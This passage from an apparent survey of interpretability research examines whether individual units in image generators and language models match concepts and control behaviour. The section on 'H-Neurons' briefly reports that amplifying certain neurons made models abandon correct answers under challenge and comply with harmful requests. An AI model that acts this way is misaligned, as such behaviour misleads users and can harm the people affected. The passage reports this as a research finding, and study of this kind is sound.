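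The same equation may explain why such directions have side effects. Moving w along a also changes most of the other 9,087 style values, because each is its own weighted sum of the same 512 numbers. When Wu and colleagues compared the three methods on gender, grey hair and lipstick, their single channels disturbed the other attributes less than the directions from GANSpace and InterFaceGAN did. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) still describes many GANSpace directions as entangled, and uses controls for a diffusion model instead.

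We can learn even less from the axes of z. The random numbers have the same distribution in every direction, so there is no reason to expect a feature to line up with one axis rather than a mixture of them. We also can't tell from a direction in z whether features line up with the channels inside the generator.

For example, researchers have found both kinds of control over faulty pictures in Progressive GANs. Bau and colleagues improved pictures by switching off 20 units. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 bad faces, found a "quality" direction in z and repaired faces by moving along it. The two studies used different generators, but their results do not conflict.

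### Blocks and directions in SDXL Turbo

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt. SDXL Turbo needs only one to four steps. Its denoising network is a U-net, which shrinks the grid and then enlarges it. Inside the U-net, 11 transformer blocks bring in information from the prompt.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), including David Bau, studied this model in *One-Step is Enough* and compared their interventions with those in *GAN Dissection*. They ablated the 11 blocks one at a time, looked at the resulting pictures, and selected the four that made the most difference. Block down.2.1 affected the whole composition, including the size and orientation of objects. Block up.0.0 added local details, and up.0.1 added most of the colour and texture. The researchers couldn't easily describe what the fourth block, mid.0, did.

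The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each of the four blocks and got 5,120 learned directions per block, four times the number of coordinates in the output. Each direction has its own map over the picture, so a user can paint it onto a region, as in GAN Paint. One direction adds tiger stripes to whatever is under the brush. The directions in the detail block depended more on context, and the researchers think these directions often need suitable features in the neighbouring blocks to have any effect.

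For a systematic test, the researchers generated pairs of pictures from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same phrase with "pig" instead of "bunny". A segmentation program marked the animal in each picture. The researchers ranked the learned directions by how much more active they were in the pig than in the bunny, then regenerated the bunny picture while adding the pig's top directions and subtracting the bunny's. They scored the result on its similarity to the new prompt and its perceptual distance from the original picture, because a good edit makes the animal more like a pig without changing the rest of the picture.

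The researchers tried nine types of edit, with between 20 and 47 pairs each, and repeated the test with ordinary neurons (51,200 in each block). The learned directions gave a better trade-off than neurons for every type except deleting an object, where the object often just moved elsewhere. Neurons could still produce a good range of edits. Swapping the entire activation inside the marked region, a much cruder method, was also highly effective.

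This comparison is somewhat unfair to neurons. They were ranked quickly, with no search for the best set, and they came from ten layers inside each block, while the learned directions acted on the block's final output. Still, the neurons did worse than the learned directions on the same task, in a generator with a very wide range.

The test also checked the blocks' roles. Edits of colour, material, background and style used mostly up.0.1, and the other edits used mostly up.0.0. The composition block contributed little, although it had a strong effect when the researchers experimented with it by hand. This is probably because the paired pictures shared their noise and most of their prompt, so their compositions hardly differed.

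### Neurons and attention heads in diffusion models

There is direct evidence about single neurons for one property of diffusion models, their tendency to sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reports that switching off a few neurons made this much rarer and left the pictures just as faithful to the prompt, while switching off random neurons had no noticeable effect. According to *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024), searches with different groups of memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 found mostly the same neurons. These neurons therefore seem to be involved in memorisation in general rather than tied to particular pictures, which makes them more like the artifact units in GANs than the tree units.

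Attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, are larger components than neurons. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (2024) scores each of the 128 heads that link the prompt to the picture in Stable Diffusion v1 by its relevance to 34 visual concepts. A follow-up, *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026), looks at prompts for which the model draws two meanings of a word in one picture. Heads relevant to the different meanings often focused on different parts of the picture.

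### Diffusion transformers

Newer diffusion models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-net with a transformer, which has a residual stream, attention and MLP blocks. They divide the picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. Of all image generators, they are the most similar to language models in architecture, though they learn from captioned pictures.

*ConceptAttention* (2025) maps concepts such as "cat" and "sky" to regions of the picture in these models by comparing a vector for each word with the vectors of the patches. This is spatial localisation, and the maps don't depend on any single unit standing for a cat.

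Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for the blocks that matter for a concept. They measured how much the concept's words, such as "the Batman", add to the image tokens at each block. Then they generated the picture again but gave the highest-scoring blocks a neutral prompt, with "a character" in place of Batman. If Batman disappears from the new picture, those blocks were responsible for adding him.

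The results varied with the model and the concept. The important blocks were few in SANA and more scattered in PixArt-α. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, celebrities and landmarks were easier to remove this way than animals. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists tested, but Van Gogh's took around 12.

Tracing something to a block locates it only roughly, because FLUX's residual stream alone has 3,072 coordinates per token and each block contains many more hidden values. The method also shows less than the paper's title suggests. It finds where information from the prompt enters the image, but the model's information about Batman's appearance may be somewhere else, including in later blocks that never received the neutral prompt.

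Researchers studying single coordinates have mostly looked at "massive activations", a few coordinates whose values are far larger than the rest. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) identifies them in FLUX as coordinates 154 and 1446, and links them to a scaling factor that the network applies to each coordinate separately. The rotation argument does not hold with such a factor, so even the residual stream may have a privileged basis here.

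It is less clear what these coordinates do. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that disrupting them ruins fine detail but hardly changes what the picture shows, and *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds the same in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. But *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) describes them as spatially organised and able to transfer meaning from one prompt to another. Both accounts could be right if the channels can carry content but the network can also carry it in other ways. In either case, these few channels matter for every picture, so they differ from a channel for trees.

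Work on circuits in these models has moved away from native units. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium using features from transcoders, which are networks that imitate a block through a sparse set of learned features. One experiment tried to correct the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Using features from the circuit worked better than using features that were merely active together, but it still destroyed a third of the objects in the Stable Diffusion model. *D-Scope* (2026) also uses learned features, in this case from sparse autoencoders, to control diffusion transformers.

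### How broad is the evidence?

The evidence for object and attribute units comes from two generations of convolutional GANs, with subjects including churches, kitchens, faces and cars. But each network generated only one kind of image. For generators that can produce images of almost anything, most of the evidence is about blocks, attention heads and learned directions rather than individual units.

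The more general models may still have object units. Researchers changed their tools at about the same time as the models changed, and once sparse autoencoders were available, they had less reason to compare every neuron with a segmentation map. The closest thing to a direct comparison is the neuron test in SDXL Turbo, where neurons were worse controls than learned directions but did work. If object units did become rarer, we can't tell which change was responsible, because diffusion transformers differ from the dissected GANs in architecture, training method and range of subjects.

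## Do neurons in language models match concepts and control behaviour?

Researchers can study the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks with the two tests that Bau and colleagues used on GANs, matching and intervention. Text has no equivalent of the segmentation network, so researchers usually get labels from texts whose properties they already know, such as speeches in a particular language or source files in a particular programming language.

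### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a feature from a network's activations. If a probe can use every neuron in a layer, a good score shows that the layer carries the feature, but not how many neurons it takes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, from 2023, therefore limits each probe to k neurons:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ + b

The a's are the activations of the chosen neurons, and the researchers fit the weights w and the offset b to labelled examples. A probe for French classifies text as French if the score is above zero. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron, much like the threshold on a GAN unit's featuremap. If accuracy is poor at k = 1 but good at k = 50, the feature is probably spread over many neurons.

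Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because even a layer of 2,048 neurons has 1.4 billion sets of three. The researchers first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. For small k, they then used an exact search, which can prove that no other set of the remaining neurons does better. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights and retrained, repeating this in steps from 256 neurons down to one.

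They scored the probes with F1, which combines false alarms and misses. If TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The IoU from GAN dissection is TP / (TP + FP + FN) in the same notation, so we can convert it to F1. The dining-room table unit's IoU of 0.34 corresponds to an F1 of 0.51. One neuron in the probing study had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, which corresponds to an IoU above 0.90. The comparison slightly favours the neuron, because recognising a title is easier than tracing a table's outline on an 8 × 8 grid.

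The researchers probed seven open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 features in ten groups, including languages, parts of speech and facts about people.

The result of a probe depends heavily on the counterexamples. Suppose we are looking for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the counterexamples are random words, a neuron for people in general will score well. If the dataset contains only names, a neuron for anything political will also score well, because the dataset has no phrases like "the Democratic Party" that would activate it without referring to a politician.

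### Neurons for French, Go and patents

The clearest matches were context neurons, which respond to the kind of text a token is in. The researchers found neurons for French, the programming language Go and US patent documents, and 21 others. The Go neuron, in a model with 1 billion parameters, is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. The researchers suggest that such neurons help the model distinguish between different meanings of the same token.

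Setting one of these neurons to zero, a test called ablation, made the model worse at predicting text of the matching kind but barely affected its predictions of other text. Removing one neuron raised the prediction error on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000.

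So the larger model has a neuron that matches French, but the model hardly depends on that neuron. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the model may use the surrounding words to identify the text as French. The church generator had a set of 20 tree units, so a fairer comparison would remove a set of French neurons.

### Three neurons for "social security"

In early layers, the researchers searched for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", but not to their separate words. They found many that seemed to do this almost perfectly on the probing data. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

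A model can still identify the right phrase by adding the activations of several of these neurons. In an invented example, three neurons each reach 2 for "social security". Each also reaches 3 for some other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their sum is 6 for "social security" and at most 3 for any other phrase, so a threshold of 5 separates "social security" from the rest. The researchers found three real neurons in one layer whose sum separated "social security" from the other phrases almost perfectly.

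This is an example of superposition in a real model. Superposition suits short phrases because there are far too many for each to have its own neuron, but only one two-token phrase can end at any given position, so the model rarely has to represent several at once. "Social security" is localised in three neurons, none of which represents the phrase on its own.

The weights gave some indirect support. In a simple model of how neurons could detect many phrases in superposition, each neuron needs large input weights and a strongly negative offset. The researchers found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers, which they take as a sign that the early layers use much more superposition than the rest. This inference depends on the simple model being right.

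### Why a match can't prove a single meaning

A high score can be misleading. The neuron that scored above 0.95 for paper titles was active more often on other text than on titles, because titles are rare. Most of the other activations were on section headings, so the neuron responded to headings in general, but the probing dataset had too few headings to show this.

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can be as misleading as they were for the GAN's "sofa" unit. For the "prime factors" neuron, 16 of the 20 strongest examples in 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who read only those 20 would probably call it a German neuron.

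The researchers think the context neurons have single meanings, but stress that this would be hard to prove. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments. Whether these are exceptions depends on what we count as French or as code. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that no reasonable sample of text would contain it.

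A feature that needs several neurons isn't proof of superposition either, because the feature may be made of simpler ones. The researchers found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A probe for "living female soccer player" might therefore need three neurons, each with one clear meaning.

On average, features needed fewer neurons as the models grew, and some got a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, but parts of speech hardly changed. A feature can also split. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and people shouting online. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, so we can't assume the trend continues at that size.

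### When two meanings share a word

Some neurons may look polysemantic when they aren't. For example, a neuron that just detects the word "bank" would respond to both "river bank" and "investment bank", so it can seem to have two unrelated meanings. To find out how common this is, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared pairs of sentences that contained the same word or different words, with the same meaning or different meanings. They used 407 words and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

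For each pair, they measured how similar the MLP activations were at the word in question. Sharing a word made the activations more similar than sharing a meaning did, in all nine models. They expressed the difference as a ratio:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

Each term is an average similarity. If R is above zero, word form contributes more to similarity than meaning does. In GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, R fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones, as we'd expect if the model gradually identifies which meaning applies. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning, which gave an R of 0.45.

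Word form doesn't explain most polysemantic neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons flagged as polysemantic were no longer flagged. The researchers call this a conservative lower bound because they corrected for only the 50 strongest form detectors per word.

They also ablated neurons that distinguish one meaning of a word from another. In GPT-2, removing 142 neurons for one meaning raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts a text) by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Removing the neurons for the other meaning raised perplexity by 2.62 on matching sentences and by 0.10 on the rest. These neurons therefore do have specific effects, but the evidence from the first group is weaker, since removing random neurons lowered perplexity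 on the same sentences by 0.64. Removing these neurons changed the output 3 to 5 times as much as removing other neurons in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 to 13 billion.

### About 200 neurons for singular and plural

Arora and colleagues started from a behaviour and looked for the neurons responsible. They gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the correct next verb is "does", not "do", and measured the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. For each of four sentence types, they chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others.

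A good circuit has to pass two tests. In the first, the researchers keep the circuit's neurons and set all the others to their average values. In the second, they set the circuit's neurons to their averages and keep the others. If C is the circuit, C̄ all the other neurons, M the whole model and ∅ the model with every neuron at its average, and m is the average score difference between the verbs, then

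faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

As an invented example, suppose the score difference is 5 in the whole model and 1 with every neuron set to its average. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to perform the task.

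The circuits came close to perfect on both measures with about 200 of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. If we assume that no trees appear when the whole layer is off, the 20 tree units in the church generator would have a completeness of about 0.47, because the other units still drew nearly half of the tree pixels. But choosing between two verb forms is a much narrower task than drawing trees, and the attention blocks kept running throughout the test.

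Earlier circuit studies had found neurons to be much less sparse. Arora and colleagues attribute part of the difference to where those studies measured activations in the MLP block. Many used the block's output, after multiplication by the second matrix, B (the down projection). One active neuron changes nearly all of the output's 4,096 coordinates, so a circuit made of output coordinates may need thousands of them to capture one neuron's effect. Measuring the neurons before the down projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because the neurons form a privileged basis and the output coordinates do not.

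The rest of the difference came from the method for ranking neurons. Ablating every neuron separately would be slow, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from gradients, which describe how the score would respond to a small change in the neuron's activation. A common method moves the activation in steps from its value in the singular sentence to its value in the plural one and averages the gradient over the steps. Arora and colleagues replaced this with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear operations as linear for the sentence in question and needs only one gradient calculation. They used the linear version only to choose neurons and ran the ablations on the original model. With RelP, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. The researchers also report supporting results for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

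The connections between the neurons were much less sparse. Starting with the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### From Dallas to Austin

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the same model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. They traced the neurons that contributed most to the model's five most likely next tokens and found 257 for the Dallas question. They hand-picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

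The descriptions came from an automatic method. A language model proposes 20 descriptions of each neuron, and another model predicts the neuron's activations from each description. The method keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Steering the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer.

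They then tested the most influential "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions, varying its activation from zero to twice the normal value. Changing this one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most questions. This is strong evidence that a single unit can control the output, as the style channel for grey hair does. The neuron can determine which of two available answers the model gives, but other neurons must still supply "Austin" and "Texas".

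The neurons' descriptions also don't always match their group names. One of the two "Dallas" neurons is primarily about Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is about words ending in "un". Such neurons can help answer the Dallas question without being neurons for Dallas or Austin. The 23 neurons are also only 9% of the circuit, and were chosen because their descriptions made sense.

### Does a small circuit mean that the neurons are clean?

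A small circuit for one task is weak evidence about how many other tasks use the same neurons. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and each of 1,000 tasks uses 50 of them, each circuit takes up only 5% of the layer, but the average neuron takes part in 50 tasks. If those tasks are unrelated, nearly every neuron could be polysemantic even though every circuit is sparse. The three "social security" neurons are a real example on a small scale.

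Some researchers nevertheless think MLP neurons are clean enough to work with directly. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* summarises the view of Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, that MLPs are "fairly sparse and tractable already". He expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and attention.

Arora and colleagues give several reasons for starting with neurons. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations, so a circuit built from its features leaves some of the model's computation in an unexplained error term. It also relies on assumptions about features that may be wrong. Using neurons requires no extra training and introduces no such error. The researchers also suggest, more speculatively, that newer designs favour sparse neurons. Most recent models have gated MLPs, which multiply two sets of hidden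 values together, and many use a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many MLP blocks.

These are good reasons to include neurons in any comparison, but most of them concern usefulness rather than meaning. There is evidence against the idea that each neuron matches a single concept. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Word form can't explain that mixture. Larger models have more neurons, so theirs might match single concepts more often, and the context neurons suggest that some features do get their own neuron. The agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B don't settle the question, because a neuron that helps choose verbs may also do other things.

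The evidence supports the limited claim that a small share of MLP neurons can explain a particular behaviour. Showing that these neurons are clean more generally would require checking the same neurons across many unrelated tasks and kinds of text.

### Neurons for a language, a task or a hallucination

Many researchers have claimed to find neurons for a whole ability or type of behaviour. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of neurons for particular languages, for writing code and for mathematics, where intervening on the neurons mostly affected the matching ability. These sets of neurons can be large. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study of "safety neurons" in which intervening on roughly 5% of a model's neurons restored 90% of its safe behaviour. In a model like Llama 3.1 8B, 5% would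 be about 23,000 neurons.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim to have found far smaller sets of neurons associated with hallucination, when a model gives a plausible but false answer. They collected true and false answers to trivia questions and measured how much each neuron contributed to its MLP block's output while the model produced the answer. They then trained a classifier on these measurements to distinguish true answers from false ones, using an L1 penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The "H-Neurons" are the ones with positive weights, whose activity predicts a false answer.

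They compared the classifier with one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives each classifier's accuracy, in per cent, on trivia questions and on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine.

| Model | Trivia: random neurons | Trivia: H-Neurons | Invented things: random neurons | Invented things: H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
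| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 61.1 | 81.0 | 57.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

The H-Neurons did better than random neurons in every comparison but one. In Llama 3.1 8B, they did worse than random neurons on questions about invented things, and worse than a coin toss if true and false answers were equally common. In Llama 3.3 70B, only about one neuron in 100,000 was an H-Neuron, but random sets of the same size were also fairly accurate on both kinds of question. Many neurons therefore seem to carry information about whether the model is about to hallucinate, though some carry more than others.

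Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give up a correct answer when challenged and comply with harmful requests. The trend wasn't smooth, and some models became less compliant at intermediate settings. It was also weaker in the three larger models, with an average slope of 2.40 against 3.03 in the three smaller ones. The researchers conclude that the neurons drive a general tendency to comply, which would make "hallucination neurons" too narrow a name.

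Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They had each model answer every question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. Sets of two to nine neurons predicted hallucinations very well for biomedical questions, but only slightly better than chance for ordinary web questions.

The intervention had a much smaller effect. On trivia questions, Gemma's accuracy was 49.6% normally, 47.2% with its nine H-Neurons off, and 48.2% with random neurons from the same layers off. Switching off the H-Neurons rather than random ones therefore lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The researchers' significance test compared the H-Neurons-off condition only with the normal model, so it doesn't show that this difference is reliable. The drop is also unexpected if the neurons cause hallucinations,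 since switching them off should not make answers less accurate. If they drive compliance, the model may have refused more questions, which the researchers' labelling method treats as wrong answers.

They also checked whether the search would find the same neurons again. When two neurons rise and fall together, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons in the three Gemma sets they checked, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the search had not selected. Refitting the classifier on resampled data gave sets with an average overlap (IoU) between 0.45 and 0.69. When they instead used a penalty that spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons stayed at the top of the ranking.

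No neuron appeared in the sets for all three collections of questions, but a classifier trained on one collection worked better than chance on the others. The simplest explanation is that many neurons carry the signal and each search finds a different small sample of them. Unlike the tree units in the church generator, these neurons predict the behaviour much better than they control it, at least in these two models.

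### Keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues looked for neurons that a model needs whatever the task. They use "neuron" in a broader sense, for any row or column of the weight matrices in the MLP and attention blocks, so they count 1,245,184 in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a task in Chinese, and kept the neurons that were among the most active in their part of the network for all four. They then set more and more of the top-ranked ones to zero until the model failed.

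In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off just 30 neurons reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks. The same thing happened in every model tested, from Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Qwen3 with 30 billion and Mixtral 8x7B with about 47 billion, although it sometimes took thousands of neurons in the larger models. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons usually did little harm, but there were exceptions, such as Qwen3-8B, whose score on a mathematics test fell from 94.2% to 63.8%.

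Several controls support the result. Removing random neurons from the same kind of matrix, a much larger number of random neurons, or neurons with unusually large weights did not cause a collapse. The researchers found mostly the same neurons with different sets of prompts, and the average overlap was between 74% and 97% depending on the model. When they replaced the neurons' activations in Llama 3.1 8B with their average values instead of zero, accuracy still fell to zero. The model therefore depends on these activations varying from token to token.

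A score of zero may overstate how much the model has lost. One of the benchmarks is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Zero suggests that the damaged models no longer gave answers in a form the test could score. In Qwen3-8B, perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 for random neurons, so the model could still predict text fairly well. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 9.7 to 1,939, so that model had lost most of its ability to predict text.

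The keystone neurons control behaviour more strongly than any other set in these studies, but they don't match a concept. They are active on every kind of prompt, and removing them damages every ability, whereas removing the tree units left the church in the image intact. The keystone neurons are more like the massive activations in diffusion transformers than like the tree units. Ji and colleagues leave open whether much larger models also depend on so few neurons.

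## Are a network's own units better than random directions?

The GAN dissection studies left open whether a random mixture of units would match trees as well as a single unit does. If so, the layer would still represent trees, but its individual units would be no more special than any other directions.

Researchers can test this by replacing a layer's units with mixtures of them and repeating the matching. The same test works for any layer of any network, so it allows a closer comparison of vision and language models than removing trees from one model's pictures and changing another's choice of verb.

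### How the rotation test works

A rotation turns the axes of a layer's activation space but leaves the distances between the points unchanged. Take a layer with two units, whose activations are 3 and 4 for one input and 0 and 0 for another. The two points are a distance of 5 apart. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, activations a and b become

a′ = (a + b)/√2

b′ = (b − a)/√2

The first input now has coordinates 4.95 and 0.71, and its distance from the second is still 5. The rotation also loses no information, because (a′ − b′)/√2 gives back a.

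But the new units can be worse matches for a feature. Suppose that a and b are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that a has a correlation of 1 with the feature "plural subject". After the rotation, each new unit mixes a and b equally, so its correlation with the feature is 1/√2, or about 0.71 (negative for b′). The best match has fallen from 1 to 0.71, although the layer as a whole still carries the feature perfectly.

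In a bigger layer, a random rotation spreads the feature across many more axes. With 256 uncorrelated units of equal variance, the best correlation would typically fall from 1 to about 0.19. The drop is usually smaller in real layers because their units are correlated. If a few directions account for much of the variation, almost any axis picks up some of it, so random axes can also match a target fairly well.

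A rotation can also improve the match. If the feature had been a + b, the same rotation would have raised the best correlation from 0.71 to 1. Researchers therefore compare the native units with random rotations and with the best rotation they can find. If the native units match the targets no better than randomly rotated ones, the axes are arbitrary. If they do as well as the best rotation, no other axes would match the targets better.

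### Rotations in vision networks

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran an early version of this test on AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise types of place. An earlier study had reported that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If that were true, rotating a layer would change which concepts its units matched, but not how many.

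The researchers used the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and a large collection of pictures with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes. Each unit's mask was the 0.5% of positions where it was most active, and a unit matched a concept if the IoU between its mask and the concept's labelled region was above 0.04. They counted the concepts that had at least one matching unit. After a random rotation of the layer's activation space, this number was 80% lower.

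They also tried partial rotations, and the count fell further as the rotation increased. The classifier's accuracy doesn't have to change, because the later layers can undo the rotation, so a network with hardly any recognisable units can be exactly as accurate as one with many. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, reports significant drops in the count for two more versions of AlexNet, one trained on places and one on objects. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) examines which transformations of a layer leave the network's accuracy unchanged.

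The 80% figure depends partly on the threshold, since a unit whose IoU falls from 0.05 to 0.03 is no longer counted as matching a concept. Bau and colleagues say that changing the threshold did not affect their qualitative results, but it could well change the percentage.

This experiment shows that the native units match concepts that people have names for. A different question is whether separately trained networks end up with the same units, which researchers can test without naming any concepts. Many standard measures of similarity between networks can't answer it, as Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out, because they ignore rotations. One of them, the Procrustes distance, rotates or reflects one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures what is left over. Khosla and Williams replaced the rotation with a reordering of the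 units:

Procrustes distance = smallest ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

matching distance = smallest ‖X − YP‖ over all reorderings P

In X and Y, each row is an input and each column is a unit. If Y contains the same units as X in a different order, both distances are zero. If Y contains mixtures of X's units, like a′ and b′ above, only the Procrustes distance is sure to be zero. For networks of different sizes, the researchers could match each unit partly to several units in the other network. They found that the responses of individual units were more similar across networks than expected by chance, even in deep layers.

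In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues extended this to many types of brain data and to deep convolutional networks trained on natural sensory stimuli. They found consistent axes across individual brains, across artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The axes also had practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and fewer connections to later stages. Nobody had assigned meanings to the networks' axes in advance, so the agreement is not simply a product of human labels.

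### Rotations in 12 language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the rotation test to 12 language models. They used GPT-2 with 124, 355 and 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, Mamba with 130, 370 and 790 million, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, Gemma 3 with 1 billion, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion, and Pythia with 160 million. All of these are transformers except Mamba, which has a different architecture for processing sequences.

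The units in this study are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. The researchers averaged each coordinate's activations over the tokens in a sentence to get one value per sentence. They left out the first token, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token, because activations there were often orders of magnitude larger and inflated the results.

For each unit of the target, such as a coordinate in another model, the researchers used one set of sentences to find the coordinate that correlated with it most strongly, positively or negatively. They then measured the pair's correlation on different sentences, because with hundreds of coordinates to choose from, some would match by luck. The score is the average of these correlations over all the target's units. For the random condition, the researchers averaged the score over ten rotations.

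Several target units can share the same match. Khosla and Williams warn that this makes wide networks look similar to everything, because a network with many units is likely to contain one close to any target. In the rotation test, however, the native and rotated versions have the same number of axes, so width alone doesn't favour the native units.

The researchers first compared Pythia with the other 11 language models, and with a second Pythia of the same size trained from a different random start, using 627 sentences. The average score was 0.27 for the native coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.027, and it was positive for all 12 pairs. The effect is consistent but small, since correlations of 0.27 and 0.25 correspond to about 7% and 6% of the variance. The two Pythias were more alike than any other pair,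 with a native score of 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by a similar amount.

The second target was brain activity, recorded in two earlier experiments while people read the same sentences in a scanner. De Varda and colleagues tried to match the activity of voxels, which are small blocks of brain tissue, in regions that respond to language. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The native score was higher than the rotated score for all 12 models in both experiments.

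These correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even for the most reliable voxels, which the main analysis used, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.089 in one experiment and 0.131 in the other. When the researchers counted only positive correlations as matches, the advantage of the native coordinates in the second experiment became marginal. They attribute this to an oddity of the largest GPT-2, whose late-layer coordinates all vary together along one direction.

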